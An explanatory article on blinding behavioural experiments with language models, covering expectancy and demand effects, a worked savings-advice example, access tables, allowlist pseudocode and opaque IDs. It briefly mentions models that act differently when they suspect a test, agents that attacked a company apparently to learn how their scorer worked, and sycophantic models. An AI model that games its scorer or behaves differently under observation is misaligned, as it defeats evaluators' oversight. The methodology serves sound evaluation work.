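# Blinding a behavioural experiment on a language model

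## What blinding means when the participant is a language model

Blinding, or masking, means withholding information from the participants in an experiment, or from the people who run and score it, when that information could change how they act or what they record. In a blinded drug trial, the patient does not know whether the pill contains the drug, and often the doctor who assesses the patient does not know either. MacCoun (2020), in *Blinding to Remove Biases in Science and Society*, treats blinding as a form of deliberate ignorance that is useful in analysing data, reviewing papers and screening job applicants.

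Researchers run behavioural experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Such an experiment often needs several models. One is under test, another plays the customer or patient it talks to, and others grade the conversation. Blinding means giving each model only the information its job requires. Experimenters can check what they told a model much more easily than what they told a human participant, but it is harder to know what the model could work out anyway.

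### Clever Hans, expectancy and demand

The best-known example of why blinding matters is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes tests in which experimenters showed the horse a number. He tapped it correctly in 98% of the 42 tests where the questioner knew the number and in 8% of the 49 where the questioner did not. For sums, his owner, Mr von Osten, whispered one number in his ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that nobody present knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, against 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the total. The questioners were unintentionally cueing him with a slight upward jerk of the head when the taps reached the right number.

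Blocking that cue took some care, and a blind that doesn't fully block it can be worse than none because people rely on it. With large blinders on, Hans answered 6% of questions correctly when he certainly could not see the questioner and 89% when he could. An earlier, smaller pair may have let him peer over the edge, and Pfungst had to class 39 of 108 tests as undecided. Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten had counted such doubtful tests as blind, so the horse seemed to need no visual cue at all.

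Psychologists call it an expectancy effect when an experimenter's belief about the result helps to produce it. Rosenthal (1963), in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, reports three experiments in which 30 experimenters had about 375 people rate photographs of faces on a scale from −10 (extreme failure) to +10 (extreme success). The researchers told some experimenters to expect an average of about +5 and the others to expect about −5. All of them read out the same instructions. In each experiment, every experimenter who expected high ratings got a higher average than every experimenter who expected low ones.

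Rosenthal and Fode (1963), in *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat*, tried the same thing with animals. As Rosenthal later described it, 12 psychology students each received five rats of the same strain. Six students were told that their rats came from stock bred to run mazes well, and the other six were told to expect poor performance. The rats described as good maze runners learned better. Rosenthal also mentions a thesis by Ursula Ekren that found no effect with 8 experimenters and 32 subjects on an intelligence test, though it is doubtful whether her experimenters had picked up the expectations she meant to give them.

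Subjects have expectations too. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used the term "demand characteristics" for the sum of the cues that convey a hypothesis to a subject, and argued that volunteers try to be "good subjects" who help confirm the hypothesis. When he asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they asked why, whereas people who had first agreed to take part in an experiment asked where to do them. The procedure can itself be a cue, because anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can see that somebody expects a change. In one of Orne's own studies, the effect appeared only in subjects who could state the hypothesis, and he thought that no experiment could be free of such cues.

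How much demand characteristics distort results is open to dispute. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. This is less reassuring about language models than about people, since developers train models to do what a prompt seems to ask for, and a model may well be a better "good subject" than Orne's students were.

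### The savings-plan experiment

In an invented experiment on financial advice, an adviser model talks to a simulated client and recommends one of three savings plans. The researchers want to know whether the adviser pushes harder when the plans are described in terms of losses instead of gains. For example, "96 of every 100 savers kept their whole deposit" and "4 of every 100 savers lost part of their deposit" state the same fact. The *frame* is the wording that varies while the facts stay the same.

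Each of the 60 clients has a profile (age, attitude to risk, when they will need the money) and a plan that suits them best, and the adviser sees neither. Each client has five conversations under each of the two frames, which makes 600 conversations. Three judges then each rate how much pressure the adviser applied in every conversation, which makes 1,800 scores.

The adviser is the *tested model*, whose behaviour the experiment measures. The client is the *target*, and the model that plays the client is the *target simulator*. The *judges* can be models or people. An ordinary program, the *orchestrator*, builds each prompt and passes messages between these roles.

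Three items have to stay away from the adviser:

- the *frame label*, which is the experimenter's name for a frame, such as "loss condition";
- the *candidate IDs*, which are the experimenter's identifiers for the options under comparison, here the three plans;
- the *target information*, which is the client's profile and best-suited plan.

Here is a prompt for the adviser that contains all of them.

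```
[framing_study_v3 | condition=LOSS | client_017]
You are a savings adviser. Your client is 61, dislikes risk and
will need the money in two years. Best fit: steady.
Talk with the client and recommend one of these plans.

steady_CORRECT   Average return 3% a year. Withdraw at any time.
                 4 of every 100 savers lost part of their deposit.
growth_DECOY     Average return 6% a year. Withdraw at any time.
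                 22 of every 100 savers lost part of their deposit.
locked_DECOY     Average return 4% a year. No withdrawals for 5 years.
                 2 of every 100 savers lost part of their deposit.
```

The corrected version is shorter. The error happens by accident, when a program pastes a whole row of the experimenter's spreadsheet into a template or a logging routine adds a header to everything it processes.

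```
You are a savings adviser. Talk with the client, find out what the
client needs, and recommend one of these plans.

Plan A   Average return 6% a year. Withdraw at any time.
         22 of every 100 savers lost part of their deposit.
Plan B   Average return 4% a year. No withdrawals for 5 years.
         2 of every 100 savers lost part of their deposit.
Plan C   Average return 3% a year. Withdraw at any time.
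         4 of every 100 savers lost part of their deposit.
```

The word "lost" has to stay. In the gain frame, only the last line of each plan changes, to the number of savers who kept their whole deposit (78, 98 and 96). The orchestrator shuffles the plans and their letters for each conversation and records which is which where the adviser cannot read it.

The frame label damages the main comparison because an adviser that sees "condition=LOSS" in its prompt can produce whatever the literature on loss framing would predict, and the researchers cannot tell that apart from a response to the wording. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) provides some evidence that names matter this much. It tested classic psychological effects on language-model agents in 41,904 trials and found that some effects "must be invited by naming the experiment". The study had not yet tested incorrect names,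 so it does not show whether the right name is needed or whether any name would do. An adviser that reads "framing study" might instead produce unusually even-handed advice, as Orne suspected that subjects who see the purpose too plainly try especially hard to be honest.

The label also causes problems in the other roles. A judge who reads "LOSS" is in the position of Rosenthal's experimenters and may find the pressure that the hypothesis predicts. A target simulator that reads it may play a more frightened client, so that the adviser responds to a different client in each frame.

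A revealing candidate ID affects which plan the adviser picks. "steady_CORRECT" gives away the answer, but even "baseline" or "new_version" would hint at the result the experimenter hopes for, so the recommendation would partly reflect the names.

Target information makes the adviser look better than it is. An adviser with the profile in its prompt doesn't need to ask the client anything, so the share of correct recommendations measures how well it reads the profile rather than how well it advises. Target information can also hide a real framing effect, because wording has little influence on an adviser that has the answer in both frames. This is the Clever Hans problem in its original form. It can also arise through the target simulator, which plays the client from the profile and may inadvertently reveal the answer in conversation.

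### Randomisation and allocation concealment

Randomisation, a separate safeguard from blinding, assigns treatments to units by chance so that the groups do not differ systematically at the start. Allocation concealment keeps the people who assign the units from knowing which treatment comes next, so they cannot steer a promising case into the group they favour. Blinding covers what happens after assignment. NC3Rs' *Blinding (masking)*, guidance from a British organisation for animal research, applies it to the conduct of the experiment, the assessment of results and the analysis. The analyst has to know which animals are in the same group, but not which treatment each group received.

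In the savings experiment every client meets both frames, so nobody can steer a client into one of them. The order of the conversations and the letter each plan gets are still random. The remaining allocation problem is reruns. If a network error cuts a conversation short, a researcher who can see its frame and where it was heading can repeat it or drop it as they prefer. Even an experiment with flawless randomisation can still reveal the condition to the model by printing it at the top of every prompt.

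The phrase "double-blind" is not very helpful here, because it leaves out who is blind to what. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore avoided it in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* and described each barrier separately. They asked nine models that accept images to describe animations of moving triangles, to see whether the models would attribute intentions to the shapes. The prompt contained no condition label. Code stopped the tested models from reading the judges' files, and the judges saw *opaque IDs*, identifiers that reveal nothing, instead of the tested models' names. But the judges received each clip's condition, because the scoring method, which psychologists had devised for human raters, requires it.

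### What changes with a language model

A human participant arrives with a history, hears the experimenter's tone of voice and may have talked to earlier participants, so no experimenter can list all the information the participant has. A language model has two sources of information, its context (all the text and images it receives during the conversation) and whatever it learned in training.

Anyone can check whether the context is blinded by looking at which text reached each role. The orchestrator can save every prompt in full, and searching 600 saved conversations for "condition=" takes a moment. Rosenthal's experimenters read identical instructions and still somehow conveyed their expectations, whereas two copies of a model that receive identical text receive nothing else from the experimenter. The check is harder when the model can open files, search the web or carry a memory from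 one conversation to the next, because everything it retrieves this way becomes part of its context.

The experimenter can hide only the name of the frame from the adviser, not its wording. The adviser must read that 4 of every 100 savers lost part of their deposit, because that sentence is the treatment. Similarly, surgeons cannot perform an operation without knowing which one it is.

An experimenter also cannot withhold what the model learned in training. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 social simulations built on language models, separates this problem from badly written prompts. One of its six requirements is that instructions should not steer the model towards a result. Another, "unawareness", is that the model should not know the hypothesis, the design or the evaluation criteria. A neutral prompt can meet the first requirement and still fail the second, because the training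 data include the classic experiments and the model may recognise one from the set-up alone.

### Four kinds of ignorance

A claim that the tested model was blind can mean that it lacked information about the label, the other conditions, the hypothesis, or the fact that it was being tested. In practice, a model can have some of this information without the rest. An *information barrier*, a restriction enforced outside the models on what can enter a role's context, withholds some kinds more reliably than others.

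Blinding can keep the adviser completely ignorant of the label. The experimenter invented the label, so the adviser does not have it unless it appears in the context. The adviser may still notice that the plans are described in terms of losses, because it has to see the wording.

The model's ignorance of the other conditions is nearly as secure. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) describe the usual method, in which each prompt presents a single condition and does not mention that others exist. If every conversation also starts from an empty context, the adviser in the loss frame cannot read the gain version, though it could guess that one exists. However, a model blinded this way makes up missing details from the prompt, and those details can change with the condition. When Gui and Toubia had a model play a shopper and state what the shopper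 had last paid for a product, the past price it gave rose with the current price they had set, whereas a real person's past purchases are fixed before the experiment begins. A loss frame might likewise suggest a shakier bank or a worse economy, which the researchers never intended to vary.

A barrier can guarantee only that nobody has told the model the hypothesis. The model can still infer what the experiment is about from legitimate material, which is called *recognition*. In the PIMMUR audit, six recent models named the goal of a simulation from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. A hypothesis about loss framing is easy to guess because textbooks use it so often, so an unfamiliar one should be safer.

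The hardest thing to hide from the model is that it is being tested. Even if the experimenter deletes every mention of a study, the model may suspect one because the client answers in tidy paragraphs and there are exactly three plans to choose from. A model can have this belief, called *evaluation awareness*, without knowing the condition or the hypothesis. Its effect on the results depends on what the researchers want to measure. If the adviser suspects a test equally often in both frames and applies less pressure by the same amount in each, the difference between the frames stays the same, but the average level of pressure is a poor guide to how the adviser would treat a real client. If the loss wording makes the adviser more likely to suspect a test, the difference between the frames becomes unreliable too.

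## Deciding who may see what, and enforcing it in code

An information barrier withholds only what somebody has decided to withhold. Researchers often decide this one prompt at a time, while thinking about something else, which is how a frame label ends up in a header. It is safer to draw up a table of who may see what before anyone writes a prompt, with one row for each piece of information and one column for each role, including the human ones. The SPIRIT statement, a guideline for clinical trial protocols, similarly advises that a protocol state whether participants, care providers and outcome assessors are blind. Trials can also blind data analysts and the people who write the paper.

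### An access table for the savings experiment

In this table, "as spoken" means a role receives the information only if it comes up in the conversation. "Coded" means the analyst sees a neutral code, such as "group 1" or "group 2", until the analysis is final.

| | Adviser | Simulated client | Judges | Prompt writer | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame wording | yes | as spoken | as spoken | yes | no |
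| Frame label | no | no | no | yes | coded |
| Plan descriptions | yes | as spoken | as spoken | yes | no |
| Candidate IDs | no | no | no | yes | coded |
| Client profile | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Best-suited plan | no | no | no | no | coded |
| Tested model's name | no | no | no | yes | coded |
| Hypothesis | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Scores | no | no | own only | once prompts are final | yes |

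Several of these cells are open to argument. The adviser will repeat the figures on its plan sheet, so the judges will read that 4 of every 100 savers lost part of their deposit, and they can often work out the frame from that. Deleting those sentences would hide the frame, but it would also remove some of the pressure from the conversation the judges rate, because repeating a loss to a nervous client is one way of applying pressure. It seems better to leave the sentences in and claim only that the judges were blind to the label and the hypothesis.

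The simulated client needs the profile to play its part, but it has no use for the best-suited plan. Real clients don't know which plan suits them, which is why they see an adviser. A simulator that had the answer could resist two of the plans and warm to the third. (The profile itself can still slip out in what the client says, and preventing that takes separate safeguards.)

The judges should not see the client's profile, though the case for showing it is stronger, since pushing a plan with no withdrawals for five years seems worse when the client needs the money in two. If they saw it, a high score could mean either heavy pressure or bad advice, and the experiment is about pressure. The orchestrator can check the advice by comparing the recommended plan with the best-suited one, and no judge needs to know which plans those are.

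In the row for the model's name, "no" for the adviser means only that the orchestrator doesn't supply the name. The adviser may well have learned it in training. The row matters more for the judges and the analyst, mostly when the researchers compare several advisers, because a judge or the analyst could favour one of them.

The person who writes both frames can't be blind to them. A writer who expects more pressure in the loss frame may also make the loss version more urgent in other ways. A second reader who doesn't know the hypothesis can check that the two versions state the same facts. The SPIRIT statement describes a trial of light therapy for depression whose participants didn't know the hypothesis. The researchers told them that the study compared two forms of light therapy, without saying that they expected bright blue light to work and had included dim red light as a placebo. The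 experimenters could likewise tell the second reader only that the study compares two ways of presenting savings plans. The writer shouldn't see any scores before the prompts are final, or they may keep revising until a difference appears.

The analyst can see the full profiles but only a code for the frame. Every client meets both frames, so a profile gives no clue to the frame. In one trial quoted in the SPIRIT statement, an employee outside the research team entered the data in separate sheets so that the researchers could analyse them without knowing who had received what. The orchestrator can do this job in the savings experiment, but if each frame has one fixed code, an analyst who learns the frame of a single conversation knows the frame of all 600.

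### From the table to the code

The first step is to write an *allowlist* of the fields each role may receive. The program copies only those fields into the role's prompt. In the pseudocode below, `row` is the experimenter's full record of one conversation, including the frame label, the candidate IDs and the best-suited plan. The `plan_sheet` field is the finished text about Plans A, B and C that the adviser reads.

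```
ALLOWED = {
    "adviser": ["plan_sheet"],
    "client":  ["profile"],
    "judge":   ["transcript"],
}

def build_prompt(role, row):
    fields = {}
    for name in ALLOWED[role]:
        fields[name] = row[name]
    return fill(TEMPLATES[role], fields)   # stops if a placeholder stays empty
```

An allowlist, which passes on only the named fields, is safer than deleting the forbidden fields and passing on the rest of the row. The two programs produce identical prompts at first. But suppose a colleague later adds a column called `reviewer_note`, with remarks such as "should pick steady", and nobody puts it on the list of fields to delete. The deleting program would send the column to the adviser, and the results would still look plausible, whereas the allowlist would leave it out. If somebody forgets to allow a field that the adviser needs, the template is missing a value and the program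 stops at the first conversation.

Deletion is also hard to do thoroughly. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) had two models rewrite a description of a person for a reader who was not supposed to know the person's race or gender. GPT-4.1 never left in an explicit mention of either. But after an instruction to ignore race and gender, it left a gendered pronoun in 33% of its rewrites, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so in 78%. A search-and-replace script has a similar weakness, because it removes only the forms its author thought of.

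An allowlist checks field names, not their contents. If the text of a profile ends with "Best fit: steady", the program will send that to the simulated client with the rest of the profile. Somebody has to read the fields that people fill in by hand.

The second step is to open a new session for every role in every conversation, and the third is to relay only what each side says to the other.

```
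def run_conversation(row):
    adviser = new_session(ADVISER_MODEL, build_prompt("adviser", row))
    client  = new_session(CLIENT_MODEL,  build_prompt("client", row))
    transcript = []
    message = OPENING_LINE                 # the same in all 600 conversations
    for turn in range(MAX_TURNS):
        message = spoken_text(adviser.reply(message))
        transcript.append(["Adviser", message])
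        message = spoken_text(client.reply(message))
        transcript.append(["Client", message])
    return transcript
```

Each session starts empty and belongs to one role, so the adviser's context contains only its own prompt, its own replies and the client's spoken words. The function `spoken_text` keeps the message and discards the rest of the model's output, such as tool calls or the reasoning that many models write before they answer. This matters most for the client, because its simulator may well reason, "my profile says I need the money in two years, but I won't mention it yet", and an orchestrator that forwards the complete reply would reveal that detail to the adviser.

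The last step separates the scoring from the conversations.

```
# Program 1 runs the conversations. It cannot open SCORES.
save_new(TRANSCRIPTS, row["opaque_id"], run_conversation(row))

# Program 2 starts after the last conversation has ended.
for opaque_id, transcript in TRANSCRIPTS:
    prompt = build_prompt("judge", {"transcript": transcript})
    for model in JUDGE_MODELS:
        score = new_session(model, prompt).reply()
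        save_new(SCORES, [opaque_id, model], score)
```

The judges also get a new session for each of the 1,800 scores, because a judge that rated all 600 conversations in one session would soon detect that there were two kinds.

In the simplest version of the experiment, the adviser has no tools and can't open files. If it can run Python on the experimenter's machine to do sums, it can also open any file that the experimenter's account can. The experimenter then has to keep the profiles, the judges' instructions and the scores on another machine, or under an account that the tool has no permission to use. An agent may go looking for such material. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to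 be trying to find out how their scorer worked.

### A harness with two firewalls

Zhang and colleagues enforced this kind of separation in their study of moving triangles with two barriers in code, which they call firewalls. The first blocks the tested models from accessing the judges' files and the registry that links each model's display name to an internal identifier. The second keeps the display names out of the judges' prompts.

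The tested models in that study don't appear to have had tools for opening files, so the first firewall probably guards mainly against mistakes in the program that builds the prompts. The firewall is still worth having, because the leaks in the faulty savings prompt were mistakes of this kind.

The harness also writes each result to a new file, using a setting that makes the write fail if a file of that name already exists. This prevents anyone from silently overwriting an earlier run, for instance to replace a disappointing score. `save_new` in the pseudocode above does the same. Someone could still delete the old file first, so the setting protects better against accidents than against deliberate cheating.

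Zhang and colleagues avoid the term "double-blind" because their judges know each clip's condition and see a one-sentence summary of its script, such as "the large triangle coaxes the small triangle out of the box". The judges need the summary for one of the two scores, which measures how well a description fits the intended story. The other score measures how much intention the description attributes to the triangles, and knowing the condition could sway it. An audit of the judges' prompt later found that it also included one item the original human raters never had. In an access table, the judges' column would read "yes" for the condition and "no" for the model's name.

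### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Leaving the profile in the adviser's prompt and adding "ignore the client's profile" would be less work than removing it, but this only works if the adviser can disregard what it has read. Research on hindsight bias has found that people can't reliably reconstruct what they would have thought without a piece of information, even when they try. Christian and Mazor tested whether language models do any better.

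The researchers used 65 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and in which the person would always want a "yes". Each scenario came in eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, which makes 520 prompts. A ninth version mentioned neither attribute and referred to the person as "they". The model's answer to this version shows what the same decision-maker would have done without information about gender or race, a correct answer that studies of people lack.

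They measured the log-odds of "yes" against "no" for each prompt, in logits. An increase of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table shows the average distance between a model's answers with the extra information and its answers to the blind versions, so zero would mean the information made no difference.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
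| "Do not discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore all gender and race information" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "What would your decision have been if you didn't know?" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A version without race and gender, later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

All these instructions moved the answers further from the blind ones, and the instruction to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. In a scenario about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 originally favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits. When told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it favoured female applicants by 1.95 logits.

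The instructions partly reduced the models' average preference for one group over another, but the individual answers ended up far from those a blind model would give. A researcher who looked only at group averages could wrongly conclude that telling the model to ignore the information had worked. The last row of the table shows this most clearly. The researchers placed a cleaned-up scenario in the conversation, as though the model had written it, and asked the model to imagine that it had never seen the original. Race and gender no longer had a statistically significant effect on the answers, but the answers were much further from the blind ones than with no instruction. Some of that distance may come from the added text, since any change to a prompt can shift a model's answers. Even so, an experimenter who wants the answer the model would give without the information does not get it.

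Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that could send a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model that had no access to the conversation so far. After the instruction to ignore race and gender, Qwen called its copy in only 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%, and the prompts they sent often contained pronouns that revealed gender. The researchers therefore redacted the prompts themselves and showed each model the blind copy's answer as if the tool had returned it. Both models mostly adopted that answer. Their decisions were closer to the blind ones than with no instruction, and no significant preference for any group remained.

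A second experiment shows why a model that consults a blind copy of itself can still be biased. It used 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between flatmates about washing up, and each prompt gave both sides and labelled one as the user's own. By default both models strongly favoured the user, and telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party instead. The blind copy saw "Person D" and "Person Q" in place of "me" and "them". Consulting the copy made both models favour the user much less, but it didn't remove the bias. GPT-4.1 followed its copy in 83% of cases when the copy sided with the user and in 76% when it didn't.

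Christian and Mazor infer that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic". The figures also fit a more ordinary explanation, that the model's final answer depends on the copy's answer together with everything else in its context, including which side the user is on. Either way, the model that gives the final answer has that information about the user.

An experimenter doesn't need that model and can record the blind session's answer directly. Neither of the two models is recent by 2026 standards, and newer ones may be better at setting information aside. But testing this requires comparing them with a blind session, and a researcher who has set one up might as well use it for the experiment.

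### What evaluation frameworks send to the model

Many researchers use a ready-made evaluation framework instead of writing an orchestrator, and the framework's defaults then determine part of the access table. *Inspect* is an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs. Each Inspect test case has an `input`, which goes to the tested model as the prompt, and a `target`, which holds the ideal answer or grading guidance and goes to the scorer. Other facts about the case can go in `metadata`.

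Information stored in the metadata can reach the tested model. According to UK AISI, a built-in function called `prompt_template()` automatically substitutes any variable from the metadata into the model's prompt. If somebody adds the placeholder `{best_plan}` to the template while debugging and forgets to remove it, the adviser's prompt will include the name of the best plan in every conversation. The frame label is likely to be in the metadata too. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* includes a function that compares groups of test cases, using a metadata field to identify the groups. A researcher who wants separate results for the two frames therefore has good reason to store the label in the metadata, where the prompt template can also use it.

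An example in Inspect's tutorial deliberately shows metadata to the tested model. The model may reply "NEED_HINT", and a few lines of code then fetch a hint from the metadata and add it to the conversation. With a different field name, the same code would add the client's profile.

Metadata are also available to the judge's grading prompt. By default, Inspect shows a judge model the original input and the final answer but not the rest of the conversation, which would be useless for rating pressure that builds up over ten messages. The researcher can supply a function that controls how the history is shown to the judge, and this is a natural place for a rule that passes on only the spoken messages. If nobody names a judge, Inspect uses the tested model to grade itself.

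Other tools separate this information differently. In vitals, an evaluation package for the programming language R, the code that queries the tested model receives the dataset's `input` column, according to the reference page *Task*. A researcher has to choose to put extra information about a case into that column before the code can receive it, which is closer to an allowlist. Harbor, a format for agent tasks covered in Meridian Labs' *Task Format*, keeps the parts of a task in separate files. When Inspect runs a Harbor task, the file `instruction.md` becomes the agent's prompt, the test script goes to the scorer, and the reference solution goes to a separate routine that checks whether the task is solvable. The file names show where each part is meant to go. However, the author, difficulty, category and tags still end up in the metadata, so a careless placeholder could put a tag like "loss"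 into the prompt.

### Side channels

Information left out of the prompt can still reach the model by another route. This risk grows with the number of things the model can do besides reply.

If the adviser can run calculations in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment set up for the experiment, it can also read whatever is in it. UK AISI's *Evaluation Configuration* describes a configuration format for Inspect in which files go into the agent's own sandbox unless the destination begins with the name of another one. Its example is `victim:/root/flag.txt`, where the flag is a secret that the agent has to capture from a second machine. Without the `victim:` prefix, the secret would end up on the agent's own machine. Docker's *Sandbox environment files* recommends keeping the file that configures a sandbox outside every directory that the sandbox can open.

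Scoring inside the agent's sandbox is riskier still. In NVIDIA's evaluation framework, the tests for agent benchmarks run in the same sandbox that the agent has been modifying. This makes sense when the task is to repair a program, because the tests have to run on the repaired version. Even then, the test files should be added only after the agent has stopped, and the agent may still have changed something the tests depend on. The savings experiment doesn't need to be scored in the sandbox, because the judges need only the transcript.

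Experimenters easily overlook revealing names because they read them all day. A folder called `loss_frame` or a system variable `CONDITION=loss` reveals the condition, despite the allowlist, as soon as the adviser lists its files or settings. The sandbox's name may reveal it too. One of Meridian Labs' extensions for Inspect builds that name from the identifiers of the task and the test case, which in a careless version of the savings experiment could produce `inspect-framing_study-client_017_loss` followed by a random suffix. Some set-ups let the adviser look this name up, which is harmless if the test case has an opaque ID and the task has a neutral name.

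Tools can also return too much. If the adviser looks up the withdrawal terms of Plan B and the tool returns the whole database record, the adviser learns that Plan B is `locked_DECOY`. Programmers often give tools broad access because it is convenient. UK AISI, for instance, describes a store in Inspect that a test case's tools can share with the code that runs the conversation. A tool's output therefore needs its own allowlist. Error messages need similar care, because programmers write them to be informative. "Cannot open /study/loss/client_017.json" contains the frame and the client's number. The orchestrator can save the full message in a log for the researchers and send the adviser a fixed sentence, such as "The tool is not available."

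Conversation history causes leaks when a programmer keeps one list of messages and sends it to both models. The list usually begins with each model's instructions, so the adviser receives the client's profile in the first line. The two separate sessions in the pseudocode prevent this. Memory that lasts from one conversation to the next is worse, because each client has ten conversations. By the tenth, the adviser's memory would contain the client's circumstances and both descriptions of the plans. Switching off the memory feature isn't enough if the adviser can save files, because notes left in a sandbox also carry information into later conversations. Each conversation needs a new sandbox as well as a new session.

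Templates can leave traces that vary with the condition. Christian and Mazor took their scenarios from a 2023 dataset by Tamkin and colleagues, which contains 9,450 prompts that a language model wrote about people of different races, genders and ages. When they compared sets of prompts that should have differed only in race, 91% of the sets also differed in some other way. The unfinished phrase "a(n)" appeared in 27% of the prompts about men, 33% of those about women and 47% of those about non-binary people. In a scenario about a film award, the version with a 30-year-old Native American woman had five typing errors, while the version with a 30-year-old white man had none. If a model treats those two people differently, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the typing errors.

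They addressed this by writing each scenario once, with slots for race, gender and pronouns, and having a program produce all the versions. They estimate that one person can check 70 such templates in under two hours, whereas few teams could read 9,450 prompts. The savings experiment needs one plan sheet with a slot for the last line of each plan. With two separately written sheets, correcting even a comma in one would introduce an unintended difference between them.

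Length can also reveal a condition. The loss version of the plan sheet is four characters longer than the gain version. This is harmless for the adviser, who reads the wording anyway, but it would matter if the researchers decided after all to black out the figures before the judges saw them. If a program replaced each character with a cross, "lost part of their deposit" would become 26 crosses and "kept their whole deposit" would become 24, and a judge could learn to tell the frames apart by length. Replacing each phrase with a marker of fixed length avoids this. Larger differences are a problem for the adviser too. If the loss version also carried a paragraph of warnings, the frames would differ in length and content as well as wording, and the researchers would have to add a comparable paragraph to the gain version or drop the warnings.

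## Using opaque IDs and joining the data afterwards

The adviser, the simulated client and the judges don't see the frame label or the candidate IDs, but the researchers need both at the end to compare the frames. So they give every record an opaque ID and keep a separate *key table* that links each ID to its frame, its client and the order of its plans. The ID itself must reveal nothing, and experimenters often get this wrong.

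### How an ID gives the answer away

Entrants in the 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, had to detect breast cancer in images from 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had the disease. The winners, Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), describe in *Breast Cancer Identification* how the patient ID numbers helped them. Cancer was present in 36% of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000 and in none of the more than 1,000 patients with numbers above 4,870,000. One task was to list as many healthy patients as possible, and a single patient with cancer on the list disqualified the entry. Models that ignored the ID numbers usually made their first mistake within about 200 patients, while models that used them listed about 1,100 before making one. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cases of cancer.

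In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) describe a more extreme case, a Chinese collection of breast X-rays. In one part of the collection, a classifier given only the serial number in each patient's ID separated malignant from benign cases with an AUC of 0.99. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The file listed patients in long runs of one diagnosis, and three successive tenths of the serial numbers contained no malignant cases. This part of the collection had passed both of the researchers' planned tests, and they thought of testing the serial numbers only afterwards. Another collection showed no such pattern.

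The savings experiment could leak in the same ways. An ID such as `loss_017_planB` reveals the frame, the client and a plan. Plain numbers also reveal the frame if the orchestrator runs all the gain conversations first, because those conversations then get numbers 1 to 300 and the loss conversations get 301 to 600. Creation times can reveal the frame in the same way, and some standard ID formats, including UUID versions 1 and 7, contain the ID's creation time.

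An ID can also link records that should look unrelated. If all ten conversations with client 17 carry the number 17, a human judge can compare them and see that there are two kinds. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)*, a guide for experimenters, warns that people who know certain samples belong to the same group may score them with bias, even if they don't know which group it is.

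The requirement is that the *mutual information* between the ID and the condition is zero. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(ID; frame) = H(frame) − H(frame | ID)

H(frame) is the uncertainty about the frame before anyone reads the ID, and H(frame | ID) is the average uncertainty that remains after. If there are two equally likely frames, H(frame) is one bit, which is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the gain conversations are numbered 1 to 300, no uncertainty remains, so the ID reveals the full bit.

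Partial leaks count as well. Suppose that 225 of the first 300 numbers belong to gain conversations and 75 to loss conversations, and that the other 300 numbers have the opposite split. The remaining uncertainty about the frame is 0.81 bits, so the mutual information is 0.19 bits. Even this small leak lets a reader who guesses "gain" for low numbers and "loss" for high ones be right three times in four. Mutual information is zero only if the ID and the frame are statistically independent.

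This is a strict standard, because mutual information measures what a reader who knew the rule could learn, whereas an adviser that reads "417" in an otherwise empty context can't know that high numbers mean loss. Its advantage is that the researchers don't have to predict who will work out the rule.

The IDs must not reveal the condition, either individually or as a list. *Internet-delivered cognitive control training as a preventive intervention for remitted depressed patients*, a trial protocol, assigns even-numbered codes to one version of a computer training task and odd-numbered codes to the other. Only an independent researcher knows which is which, so nobody else can tell the version from a single code. But anyone who sees two codes can tell whether those participants got the same version, and if one participant described the task, anyone with the list of codes could work out everybody's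 version. The protocol therefore also hides the codes from the researchers in sealed envelopes and asks participants not to talk about the task.

### Drawing the IDs

The simplest way to meet the requirement is to draw every ID at random, independently of everything in the record.

```
rows = all_combinations(CLIENTS, FRAMES, REPEATS)   # 60 x 2 x 5 = 600
shuffle(rows)                                       # the order of the runs
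for row in rows:
    row["opaque_id"] = "x" + token_hex(8)           # 64 random bits
    for judge in JUDGE_MODELS:
        row["copy_id", judge] = "x" + token_hex(8)
stop_if_any_duplicates(rows)
save_new(KEY_TABLE, rows)     # where no model and no analyst can open it
```

Each conversation gets four IDs, one for its transcript and one for the copy that each of the three judges scores, for a total of 2,400. Separate IDs matter most for the analyst, who could look up the transcript behind a high score and read the frame in it if the two shared an ID.

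They also shouldn't receive the judges' copies of the text, because anyone with two copies of a transcript can match them by content, even without a shared ID. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined public collections of brain scans released without patient numbers, and recovered many of the numbers by matching the scans to an earlier release that still had them.

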